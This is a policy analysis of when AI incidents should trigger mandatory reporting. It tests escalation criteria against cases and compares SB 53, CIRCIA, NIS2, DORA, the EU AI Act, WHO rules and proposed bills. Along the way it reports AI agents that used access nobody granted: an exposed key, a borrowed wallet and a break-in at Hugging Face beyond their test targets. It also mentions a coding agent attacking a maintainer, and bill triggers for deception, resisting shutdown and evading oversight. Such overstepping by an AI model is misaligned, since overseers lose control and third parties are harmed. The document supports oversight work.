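Researchers can use a list of disclosed incidents to test a reporting rule, although the list cannot show how often AI systems carry out intrusions. They write down the criteria, apply them to each known incident and look for serious cases that the criteria miss. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed attempt of this kind for AI in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They wanted to know when one country should involve others, so "escalate" here means starting an international response, which is a higher bar than sending a report to a state office.

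### Eight criteria and their order

The researchers collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of older fields such as health and finance, and kept eight. Assessors apply them in this order:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? If not, they discard it.
2. Do the rules exclude the field in which the system operates, such as the military? The study proposes no exclusions.
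3. Has one of three especially dangerous things happened? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a dangerously capable model's weights without confirmed containment, and a developer's lack of any confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. If so, they escalate at once, even if nobody knows of any harm.
4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, they assess the group as a whole.
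5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and does the harm reach level 4, "severe", on a five-level scale? If so, they escalate.
6. Has the harm reached two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that other countries must help to contain? If so, they escalate.
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? If so, they escalate.
8. Did the incident come close to causing severe harm, through a failure that could recur elsewhere? If so, they send an alert. If not, they discard it.

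Two of the criteria the researchers rejected matter for AI-enabled intrusions. One was how autonomous the AI system was, although SB 53 makes human oversight decisive for cyberattacks. The other was how long an incident took to detect, because, they said, it depends on the monitoring rather than the incident. Leaving out detection time is reasonable for classifying incidents, but it means the study does not test how well its criteria work when an incident is discovered late.

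### The espionage campaign, gate by gate

The campaign in which hackers used Claude Code passed the first two gates because Anthropic's records showed the model's part in it and no exclusion applied. It met none of the three conditions for immediate escalation, because nobody stole weights or sought help with a weapon, and Anthropic kept control of its model and cut the hackers off. The researchers found no earlier incident to group it with. They identified damage to infrastructure and privacy, scored the harm at level 4 because the hackers had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries, and escalated the incident.

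The score looks too high, since Anthropic reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, named no victims and described theft rather than damage to infrastructure. But the result doesn't depend much on the score. An assessor who chose level 3 would have moved on to the question about borders, where confirmed harm in two countries would be enough to escalate.

The same case probably falls outside SB 53, because people approved the main steps of the attack. Gomez and colleagues write in their observations on the tests that the case "triggered a red line under SB 53", but this is hard to reconcile with the law's wording or with their own table of results, where it crosses no red line. The comparison is still useful because it shows that when a rule depends on how much harm an attack did and where, a developer doesn't have to work out how closely the attackers were supervising the model.

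### What happened to the ten incidents

The researchers put ten incidents through the gates, and also changed some facts in each to see when the result would change.

| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Escalated | Severity |
| Sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok | Escalated | Spread across borders |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
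| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalated | Spread across borders |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discarded | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discarded | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a Canadian school shooting | Discarded | AI not a cause |
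| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalated | Severity of the group |
| Disinformation planted to get into AI training data | Escalated | Severity |

Of the study's cases, Moltbook most resembles an intrusion that is understood only later. In January 2026, researchers from the security firm Wiz got into its database in under three minutes and reached about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents' accounts. Moltbook closed the hole within hours. The case led only to an alert because nobody was known to have misused the data, but only Moltbook's logs could show whether somebody else had got in before Wiz. In one of the study's variations, thieves use the tokens to move money, and the case escalates. The right classification could therefore depend on a fact that emerges months later.

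The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face happened after the study, so it is a fairer test. The result depends on how one interprets "loss of control". The study's summary recommends immediate escalation when a system "has evaded the control of its frontier developer", and OpenAI's agents clearly had. But assessors are asked whether the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down, and OpenAI could stop its tests as soon as it decided to. Under that wording, the case would probably lead to an alert rather than immediate escalation, unless investigators confirmed harm in a second country.

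### From data to definitions to triggers

Gomez and colleagues conclude that better triggers are not enough, because a trigger produces no reports unless somebody holds data that would reveal the event and the event is defined precisely enough to check against that data. Under a rule that developers must report any "serious loss of control", a developer that doesn't record what its agents do on outside websites has no data to check. If it has the records but nobody has defined "serious", two engineers can read the same log and disagree about whether the event qualifies.

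Another problem is that, for most kinds of AI incident, almost no one but the developer sees the early signs, and the developer has the least reason to report them. The researchers treat this as an argument for mandatory reporting. It is a good argument, but a rule that requires reports only after harm occurs would still leave the early signs unreported. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest mapping who can observe each stage of an incident before choosing the point at which a report is due.

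Governments are not well prepared to receive such data either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Four causes of missed incidents

Gomez and Machado list three features of current rules that cause serious incidents to go unreported, and their team's *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* adds a fourth.

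**Waiting for confirmed harm** matters most when model weights are stolen. Under the study's criteria, a developer that discovered someone had copied a dangerous model's weights, and couldn't confirm the theft was contained, would escalate that day. Under SB 53, it would wait until the theft led to an injury, which it might never hear about. The study's criteria still leave some room for argument, because the developer has to judge whether the model would give "a significant uplift" to someone misusing it.

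Assessing incidents one at a time hides patterns. Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, but no single image would have justified an international response. The same problem affects small intrusions. OpenAI's exposed key, its borrowed cryptocurrency wallet and its download of hospital data each look minor, but in all three a model used access that nobody had given it.

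The study groups incidents that happen within about 30 days of each other if they share a technical component, about 60 days if they share a setting or type of user, and about 90 days if they share a behaviour. Related incidents can fall outside these windows when one is discovered late. OpenAI discovered on 25 May that its model had used the exposed key, but it did not discover until September that the model had used the wallet on 26 June. By then more than 90 days had passed since the first discovery. The researchers had this problem with the Russian influence campaign and concede that they have no way to reopen an expired window when new evidence connects old incidents. Counting from the dates of the events and letting anyone reopen a group would mostly solve it. Assessors would still need reports from several companies to see the wider patterns, which is why the researchers think only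 a central body could do this work.

The third cause is **legal wording that nobody can test quickly**. The researchers cite the EU's AI Act, which covers infringements of laws "intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer cannot check for that in a log during an incident. The researchers associate this problem with the EU, but California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" seems just as hard to apply. They recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance.

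**Treating continuous harm as a single event** is less of a problem for intrusions than for mental health harms. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. A reporting rule that depends on a date and a cause will either never cover this kind of harm or be triggered permanently. The researchers would set a normal level and require a report when the rate rises above it, as banks do with fraud losses. A developer whose agents routinely attempt unauthorized access could track those attempts the same way.

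### Assuming the worst at first

For incidents whose severity is still unknown, the study proposes that assessors estimate how much of the damage is permanent, on a scale from 0 (everything can be restored) to 1 (nothing can). They start with the worst figure the evidence allows and lower it as they learn more. The reasoning comes from environmental economics, which holds that when a mistake may be permanent, it is valuable to keep options open until better information arrives.

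This worst-case rule is nearly the opposite of the balancing test in securities law. The hypothetical payroll company that saw a 2% chance of a $60 million theft multiplied the two numbers and filed nothing. Under a worst-case rule, it would have correctly treated the tax records as stolen from the start. But most intruders who get into a server could have copied everything on it, so the same rule would make many harmless intrusions look severe. The study offers little evidence on that drawback. Permanent damage helped justify several of the study's escalations, but the separate question about permanent damage was never the only reason for one.

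### How much weight the study can bear

The people who designed the criteria also chose the incidents, scored them and judged whether the results were sensible. Nobody else scored the same cases, so there is no measure of how often two assessors would agree. The researchers acknowledge that others might judge differently and propose exercises with outside participants.

Their results suggest that disagreement would be common. They score the Grok deepfakes at level 3 in the results but at level 4 to 5 in the discussion. They discard the military targeting systems under an exclusion that is not in their second criterion. They discard the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, although under their first criterion, assessors should provisionally keep a case when the evidence is that thin. They also suggest adding a "hold for investigation" status, which would work well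 when facts emerge late.

Ten incidents is also a very small sample, and the last two overlap, since the planted disinformation was part of the Russian campaign. The researchers picked cases to test the edges of their criteria, so the half that escalated doesn't indicate how often real incidents would. They also worked from published accounts, after most of the important facts had come out, whereas Anthropic's staff had much less information when they had to judge the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025.

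Because the criteria were designed for international use, a state could borrow only some of them. Whether an incident affects more than one country would be a poor test for what should be reported to California, since an attack on a single hospital in Fresno may not concern any other country. A state could more easily adopt the immediate triggers, the grouping of related incidents and the alerts for near misses.

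The study also misstates California's law when comparing immediate triggers, describing theft of model weights under SB 53 as reportable when it results in "death, bodily injury, or property damage". The enacted reporting definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only death or bodily injury. The property wording comes from the separate whistleblower definition, found in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. This is probably a slip, since the study gives the correct wording elsewhere. It understates the researchers' case against the reporting duty, which is narrower than they suggest.

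### Scope and triage

The review by Sidhu and colleagues helps explain why two careful teams could classify the same events differently. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires harm to have happened. Moltbook's exposed database could therefore count as an incident under one standard but not the other. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and SB 53's phrase "single incident" doesn't resolve the question.

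Before anyone applies a legal test, a company's staff have to separate real incidents from false alarms and decide how urgent each alert is. AI companies have no common severity classes, so one company may escalate an alert immediately while another leaves a similar one for days. More sensitive monitoring also produces more alerts for people to check. Monitoring misses many incidents, too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the figure may not apply to intrusions, but it is a reason not to make a reporting duty depend on an automated alert.

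There are still no larger tests of reporting criteria. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

### Missed cases against report volume

Gomez and colleagues tested only incidents striking enough to attract attention. Such a study can reveal serious incidents that a reporting trigger misses, but not how many pointless reports the trigger would generate. The numbers in the following calculation are invented for illustration.

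Suppose frontier developers notice 1,000 anomalies in a year, such as strange logins or agents getting online without permission, and 10 later prove severe. A state office wants those 10 reported within 15 days of the developer noticing the anomaly.

For the harm-based trigger, assume that developers learn of an injury by day 15 in 2 of the 10 severe cases, and that the 990 minor anomalies hurt nobody. The event-based trigger covers a short list of events, such as copied weights or an agent's escape from a test environment. Assume that staff recognise a listed event by day 15 in 8 of the severe cases and 50 of the minor ones.

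| Trigger and assumptions | Severe cases reported by day 15 | Total reports by day 15 | Reports per severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-based | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Event-based | 8 | 58 | 7.3 |
| Harm-based, if harm surfaces quickly | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Event-based, with a broad list (300 minor cases) | 8 | 308 | 38.5 |
| Event-based, if staff recognise few severe cases | 2 | 52 | 26 |

In the main comparison, the event-based trigger catches six additional severe cases but produces 56 more reports. That is about one more report a week for the office to read, which seems worthwhile. The broad list would add about six a week, nearly all of them about minor matters.

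Each column depends mainly on a different assumption. The number of reports is 10*e* + 990*f*, where *e* is the share of severe cases that staff recognise in time and *f* is the share of minor anomalies that match the list. Raising *f* by one percentage point adds about ten reports, as many as raising *e* from zero to 100% would, so the workload depends mostly on the list's length and precision.

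The event-based trigger catches 10(*e* − *h*) additional severe cases, where *h* is the share of cases in which the developer knows of harm by day 15. If harm surfaced quickly, *h* would be close to *e*, and the harm-based trigger would be better because it would catch nearly as many cases with far fewer reports. The argument for an event-based trigger therefore depends on harm surfacing slowly. Past breaches support that assumption. Marriott, for example, took 72 days after the first alert to find that an intruder had taken guests' records.

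There is much less evidence about *e* and *f*. Developers could estimate both from their own logs but have not published estimates. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission and did not treat it as an emergency. This suggests that *e* could be low wherever the rule leaves severity to their judgement. A list that named unauthorised internet access would have caught that case, but it would also have raised *f* by the number of times agents get online without permission and do nothing worse.

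## Other reporting regimes and when their clocks start

Regulators of infrastructure, banking and public health have long had to decide when organizations must report events that are not yet understood. They use low standards of belief, short first reports, numerical thresholds and lists of events that must always be reported. Each of these methods can produce a report much earlier than the state AI laws would, though it is less clear how well they work.

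### CIRCIA counts from reasonable belief

The 72-hour deadline in CISA's long-delayed rule comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, or CIRCIA. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* starts the clock when a company reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred, and it bars CISA from setting a shorter deadline. A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours. These duties don't apply until CISA issues a final rule.

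CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for its cyber incident reporting rule, and then a target of May 2026. A lapse in its department's funding postponed public meetings on the rule until June, when more than 1,200 people took part, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA sent the final text to the White House on 1 October, but its provisions are still unknown, MeriTalk reports. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. The rule may be narrower than the 2024 proposal, because many commenters asked for clearer definitions and less paperwork.

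In the proposal, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), an incident is reportable if it has any of four effects:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations;
- a disruption of its business;
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider or a tampered software update.

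The effect must actually have occurred. CISA read the statute as requiring this, so it did not adopt the phrase "could reasonably lead to" from the Department of Homeland Security's model definition. A company does not have to report an attack that its defences blocked, or a stolen password that it cancelled before anyone used it.

Access alone can be enough to meet this trigger, even though it sounds harm-based. CISA would usually treat an outsider's persistent access as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and even brief access to the most privileged systems could qualify. A company that let an intruder in by installing a tampered update would have to report even if it knew of no theft. Many of SolarWinds' customers were in that position in December 2020.

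The 72 hours start when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if it has not confirmed one. Some companies wanted the clock to start only at confirmation, but CISA replied that reasonable belief is a much lower threshold. If the cause is still unclear, a reasonable belief that someone acted without authority is enough.

CISA lets a company answer many questions in its first report with "unknown at this time" if that is true. The company must promptly send a supplement when it can fill a gap or learns that an earlier answer was materially wrong. If it finds that the incident was not serious enough to report, it can use the same form to withdraw its claim, which makes reporting early less risky.

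New information about the attacker's methods or identity would count as material, as would a significant new consequence. A change in the scale of a known effect generally would not, unless the new figure was orders of magnitude higher. By that standard, Yahoo might not have had to correct its estimate from one billion accounts to three billion.

The duty to supplement ends when the company tells CISA that the incident has concluded and has been fully mitigated and resolved. This is a weakness when a company learns the extent of an intrusion late. A company that notifies CISA in March and discovers in June what the intruder took may no longer owe a supplement, although CISA could argue that the incident had not been fully resolved.

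### Whether CIRCIA would record AI

Congress told CISA to consider how novel or sophisticated an attacker's methods were. CISA decided that this should not affect whether an incident is reportable, partly because the victim and the agency may not know this at first. An AI-enabled intrusion would therefore be as reportable as any other with the same effects.

The reports would still be more informative about AI than Form 8-K filings, because they would cover how the attacker got in and what tools the attacker used. A victim that discovered a month later that an AI agent had carried out the attack would probably have to say so in a supplement.

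Developers would have to report much less than victims. Under the proposal, a supplier does not have to report damage to its customers unless its own business is also harmed enough to require a report. If criminals used a developer's hosted model against a hospital, the developer would therefore probably have no duty to report, as under Item 1.05.

The proposal would be more likely to require a report when an agent breaks into its developer's own systems. OpenAI would probably have been covered, since the proposal reaches most large information technology firms. If so, the administrator-level break-in that its responders found in early July 2026 would have required a report before the agents obtained any secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

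OpenAI could have objected that the proposal excludes incidents caused in good faith at the system owner's request, such as an authorised penetration test that accidentally does damage. That argument is plausible for a company running a hacking test, but not very strong, because OpenAI had asked its agents to attack the test's targets, not the service that supplied their software.

### Short first reports under NIS2

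NIS2, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. Its reporting trigger is broader than CIRCIA's. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, an incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. An intrusion that could shut down a hospital's computers may therefore be reportable even if it has not done so.

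The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on by then, the organisation sends a progress report instead and the final report later. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, cautions that member states can vary some of the details.

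The early warning should contain only what the authorities need to become aware of the incident and what the organisation needs to ask for help. Where relevant, it also states whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. The recitals reprinted in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* add that reporting should not pull staff away from dealing with the incident. Staged reporting is attractive mainly because a company can honestly send a few sentences on the first day, whereas having to give a full account would encourage it to wait.

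"Severe" and "considerable" leave much to judgement, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more exact tests for cloud providers, data centres and similar businesses. An incident meets one test if it causes or could cause a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, and another if trade secrets are or could be stolen, according to Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*. A developer that sells online access to its models might count as a cloud provider, and its unreleased weights are presumably trade secrets. If so, it would have to report their theft within a day, whether or not anyone was hurt.

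Under the same regulation, a company must treat minor incidents as one significant incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together pass the financial test, according to Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024). The SEC dropped a similar idea in 2023. Because the shared cause need only be apparent, the company doesn't have to prove it first, which helps when facts emerge late. But the financial test would exclude cases like OpenAI's exposed key and borrowed wallet, which cost very little.

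### DORA's numbers and its second chance

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. According to the European Commission, DORA's reporting rules must be consistent with NIS2. They rely more on numerical thresholds than NIS2 does. According to Gomez and colleagues, these include more than 10% of clients or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states and a cost above €100,000.

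Under DORA's classification rules, an incident that affects critical services is "major", and so reportable, if it passes two of these thresholds. It also qualifies, without a second threshold, if it involves a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss, because the intruder may threaten other financial firms too. It makes sense not to wait for a count of the stolen data, since a bank often cannot tell how much an intruder has copied, even when it can count the customers who cannot log in.

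The bank must send its first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the bank learns only later that the incident is major, it has four hours from that classification. A second report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the second.

DORA therefore explicitly covers an incident that looks minor at first and proves serious months later. Its late-starting clock has the same drawback as the SEC's, since the bank classifies the incident itself. If the bank never reopens the case, the four-hour reporting period never begins. DORA also groups recurring incidents over six months, which gives banks some reason to review closed cases.

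### The EU's two routes for AI incidents

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues point out that nearly all of these require harm to have happened. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the reporting duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), add that the Act does not define a lesser "incident" or require anyone to report one.

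The best-known deadlines apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Their providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if somebody died and two days if it disrupted critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

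That postponement would matter little for most AI-enabled intrusions, because a separate duty covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models.

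The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns "undue delay" into fixed periods that depend on severity. Developers that sign it promise a first report within:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm.

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough to start it. The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. This schedule suits slow investigations better than NIS2's because the updates continue for as long as the incident does.

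The five-day period is the closest thing in current AI regulation to an event-based trigger for stolen weights, but it has two weaknesses. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The Act's definition of a serious incident also still requires harm, so a developer could argue that a theft that has hurt nobody does not yet qualify. The Code's specific mention of stolen weights is a good reason to reject that argument, since most such thefts would hurt nobody at first.

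If the break-in at Hugging Face was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report under the Code would have been due on 25 July 2026, five days after the company identified its agents' connection to the attack. It is doubtful that the Code applied to all of those agents, because most ran on the unreleased research model.

### Diseases that countries always report

The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, bind nearly every country. A country must report even a single case of a few listed diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. It must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing the evidence, and then keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and other details.

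The list of notifiable diseases works because the number of cases on the first day is almost no help in predicting the number a month later. The duty to report arises when a laboratory identifies the virus, so a doctor does not have to predict an epidemic.

The second route is at least as relevant to AI as the list, though people who cite these regulations as a model tend to mention only the list. For any other event, including one with an unknown cause, officials ask whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. They must report the event if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes. If they know too little to answer, they can consult the WHO confidentially.

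The WHO learned of the Covid-19 outbreak from public sources before China's government reported it. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked China for information the next day, and Chinese officials provided it on 3 January. The regulations let the WHO use such sources and ask a government to verify them. Without that power, it would have depended entirely on a country with reasons to be cautious.

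An AI regulator could use the same power to follow up on reports from outsiders, who usually cannot confirm whose agents they have seen. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable procedure for taking an outsider's report to a developer and requiring an answer.

### One intrusion under each regime

A hypothetical company processes payments in Europe and the United States, trains a general-purpose AI model, and has signed the Code of Practice. An intruder gets into its network on Monday 1 February 2027. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March, staff notice a strange administrator login on a payment system. By 3 p.m. they know that an outsider has been getting into the network repeatedly for weeks, but they see no sign of theft.

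On 19 April investigators find that he copied the model's weights. On 24 September the company learns that somebody used the copy to attack a hospital and that a patient died.

The table shows each regime as if it applied alone, but DORA's reporting rules replace NIS2's for financial firms. The WHO does not deal with computers, so its row shows a similar list that includes stolen model weights.

| Regime | Clock starts | First report due | Days since the intrusion began |
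|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Classification as major, 2 March, 3 p.m. | 2 March, 7 p.m. | 29 |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident, 2 March | 3 March | 30 |
| CIRCIA, as proposed | Reasonable belief, 2 March | 5 March | 32 |
| WHO-style list | Confirmation of the theft, 19 April | 20 April | 78 |
| Code of Practice | Awareness of the theft, 19 April | 24 April | 82 |
| AI Act, without the Code | Awareness of the death, 24 September | Soon afterwards, with no fixed date | At least 235 |
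| California's SB 53 | Discovery that the theft led to a death, 24 September | 9 October | 250 |

The March reports would contain little more than the fact that somebody had administrator access, and would be useful mainly if an agency had seen the same intruder elsewhere. The most important news for public safety comes on 19 April, so the rules for later facts matter more here than whether the first deadline is four hours or 72.

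If the company had kept the case open, CIRCIA would require it to report the theft promptly in a supplement, because the theft is a significant new consequence. The fixed schedules of NIS2 and DORA would work less well here. If the company thought it had removed the intruder in March, its final report would be due around 5 April, two weeks before it discovered the theft. It would then probably have to treat the theft as a newly discovered incident. Marriott's investigators took more than two months to discover the theft in its breach, so a final report after about a month is too early for some of the worst cases.

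All seven dates also depend on when the company notices signs of the intrusion. If staff had dismissed the strange login in March, none of the regimes would have required a report until April at the earliest.

### What is known about volumes and costs

There is very little public evidence on how many early reports are late, empty or useful. The most detailed figures are CISA's forecasts for its proposed rule, and no one can check them until the rule is in force.

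CISA expected 316,244 organisations to fall under the rule and to send 210,525 reports by the end of 2033, or about two reports for every three organisations. It estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion before discounting, $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. The largest cost to industry is the initial work of understanding the rule, followed by preserving data and then writing the reports.

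This weakens the objection that early reporting would be expensive for AI developers. A few dozen companies would have to learn the rules instead of 316,000. The government's share of the cost is more worrying, at roughly $5,700 per report, because someone has to run the system, read the reports and pass on warnings.

Commenters feared that CISA's definition would flood the agency with reports of low-impact incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA thought its threshold was high enough to exclude routine incidents. The dispute should be easier to settle once the rule applies, because the statute requires CISA to brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports, and part of each briefing must be unclassified.

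Under NIS2, national authorities send anonymised incident summaries to ENISA every three months, and ENISA shares its findings every six months. Like SEC filings, these summaries leave out incidents that organisations judged too minor to report.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Virologists can name smallpox in advance and test for it, but nobody can name next year's attack methods, and there is no laboratory test for "loss of control". A list for AI would therefore have to name events, such as copied weights or an agent reaching an outside system without permission, instead of methods. The list would still go out of date, which is one reason to follow Bommasani and colleagues, who recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measures behind a threshold as well as update its numbers. It would also need a second route for reporting unusual events that aren't on it.

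That second route is harder to apply to AI than to disease. Epidemiologists know roughly how many pneumonia cases to expect in a city in December, so they can recognise an unusual cluster. Developers have not published how often their agents try to get online without permission, so officials have no baseline to compare a report against.

DORA's numerical thresholds also suit AI developers poorly. A bank knows who its clients are and when its services stopped, but a developer whose model helped an intruder may not know who the victims were, let alone whether there were more than 100,000. Thresholds based on what a developer can see, such as the number of outside systems its agents entered, would work better than thresholds based on the damage.

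The biggest difference is who has to report. CIRCIA, NIS2 and DORA mostly collect reports from victims, who often want help and can blame a criminal. An AI developer may have to report that its own model caused the damage. CIRCIA gives reporting companies some protection against liability and exempts their reports from public records requests, but these protections do less to encourage a company that could be sued over the incident itself. Governments have a similar reason not to report disease outbreaks, because they may lose trade and tourism. But the WHO can compare a government's account with those of doctors, journalists and neighbouring countries, while the evidence of what an agent did during a test may exist only in its developer's logs.

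## Proposals to change the triggers for frontier AI

Four proposals from 2026 would lower the threshold for reporting incidents at frontier developers. Two are bills in Congress, one is a set of recommendations to California's legislature, and one is OpenAI's policy for itself. Only OpenAI's policy is in effect, and no regulator enforces it. Companies still decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November 2026.

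### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be reportable, as would any loss of control of the model. Deception of the developer would still count only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The fourth trigger, harm from an actual catastrophe, would be the only one that requires harm.

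The change matters most for stolen weights. In the earlier example of a theft that a developer notices on 16 March 2027, the report would be due on 19 March instead of 5 October. Loss of control is less straightforward, because the bill does not define it.

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it occurred, and 24 hours to tell the police if someone's life is in imminent danger. The report would go confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and any state attorney general could opt in to receive a copy. The developer could amend its report but would have no express duty to do so. The penalty could reach $1 million for each day the report is late, whereas SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation.

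The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced, has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It would require reports of:

- a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of weights, and attempted thefts that had a credible prospect of success;
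- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- a model's unprompted ability to speed up AI research in ways that could seriously affect public safety;
- near misses that posed a serious risk and that the developer's safeguards did nothing to stop.

The near-miss trigger is well drafted. If an agent copied the passwords to a city's water system and did no harm only because the city had changed them the day before, the developer would have to report it, but it would not have to report an attack that its own safeguards blocked. The capability triggers are odder because a capability does not occur on a particular day, and they make an incident report more like a warning about a model.

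The developer would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of these events had occurred, and sooner if the risk was imminent or continuing. The Secretary would have to pass urgent news to ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. The first report could be incomplete, but the developer would have to supplement it as material facts emerged. It would also have to state when it discovered the facts, a date that companies often leave out when they amend a Form 8-K. The Commerce Department would decide by regulation which models and developers the duty covers.

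Neither bill had become law by early December. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Trahan's November outline of a revised FRONTIER Act suggests she plans to. Both bills give officials 180 days to set up the reporting system, so even if one became law in January, reports might not begin until the middle of 2027.

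### California's recommendations

On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The list of proposals in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* gives the Hugging Face attack as the example. Less than six weeks before the order, the state's emergency office had told legislators that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

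An 85-page report released on 18 November proposes extending disclosure to loss-of-control cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident.

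Forty-eight hours is shorter than the general deadline in either bill, but when the clock starts matters more. If it started at discovery of a critical safety incident, as SB 53's 15-day clock does, a developer that had not yet decided whether its agents were out of control could claim to have discovered nothing. A reasonable-belief standard like New York's would be a bigger improvement than cutting SB 53's deadline by 13 days. The order was about loss of control, so unless legislators also amend the weight-theft category, the theft of a model would still be reportable only after the model injured somebody.

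The recommendations need legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

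### OpenAI's framework and the White House

Under the framework that OpenAI published on 16 September, any employee can flag a model's behaviour as misaligned, even if it harmed no one. Misaligned means inconsistent with the model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Senior safety and alignment staff decide what to investigate and what to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex ones.

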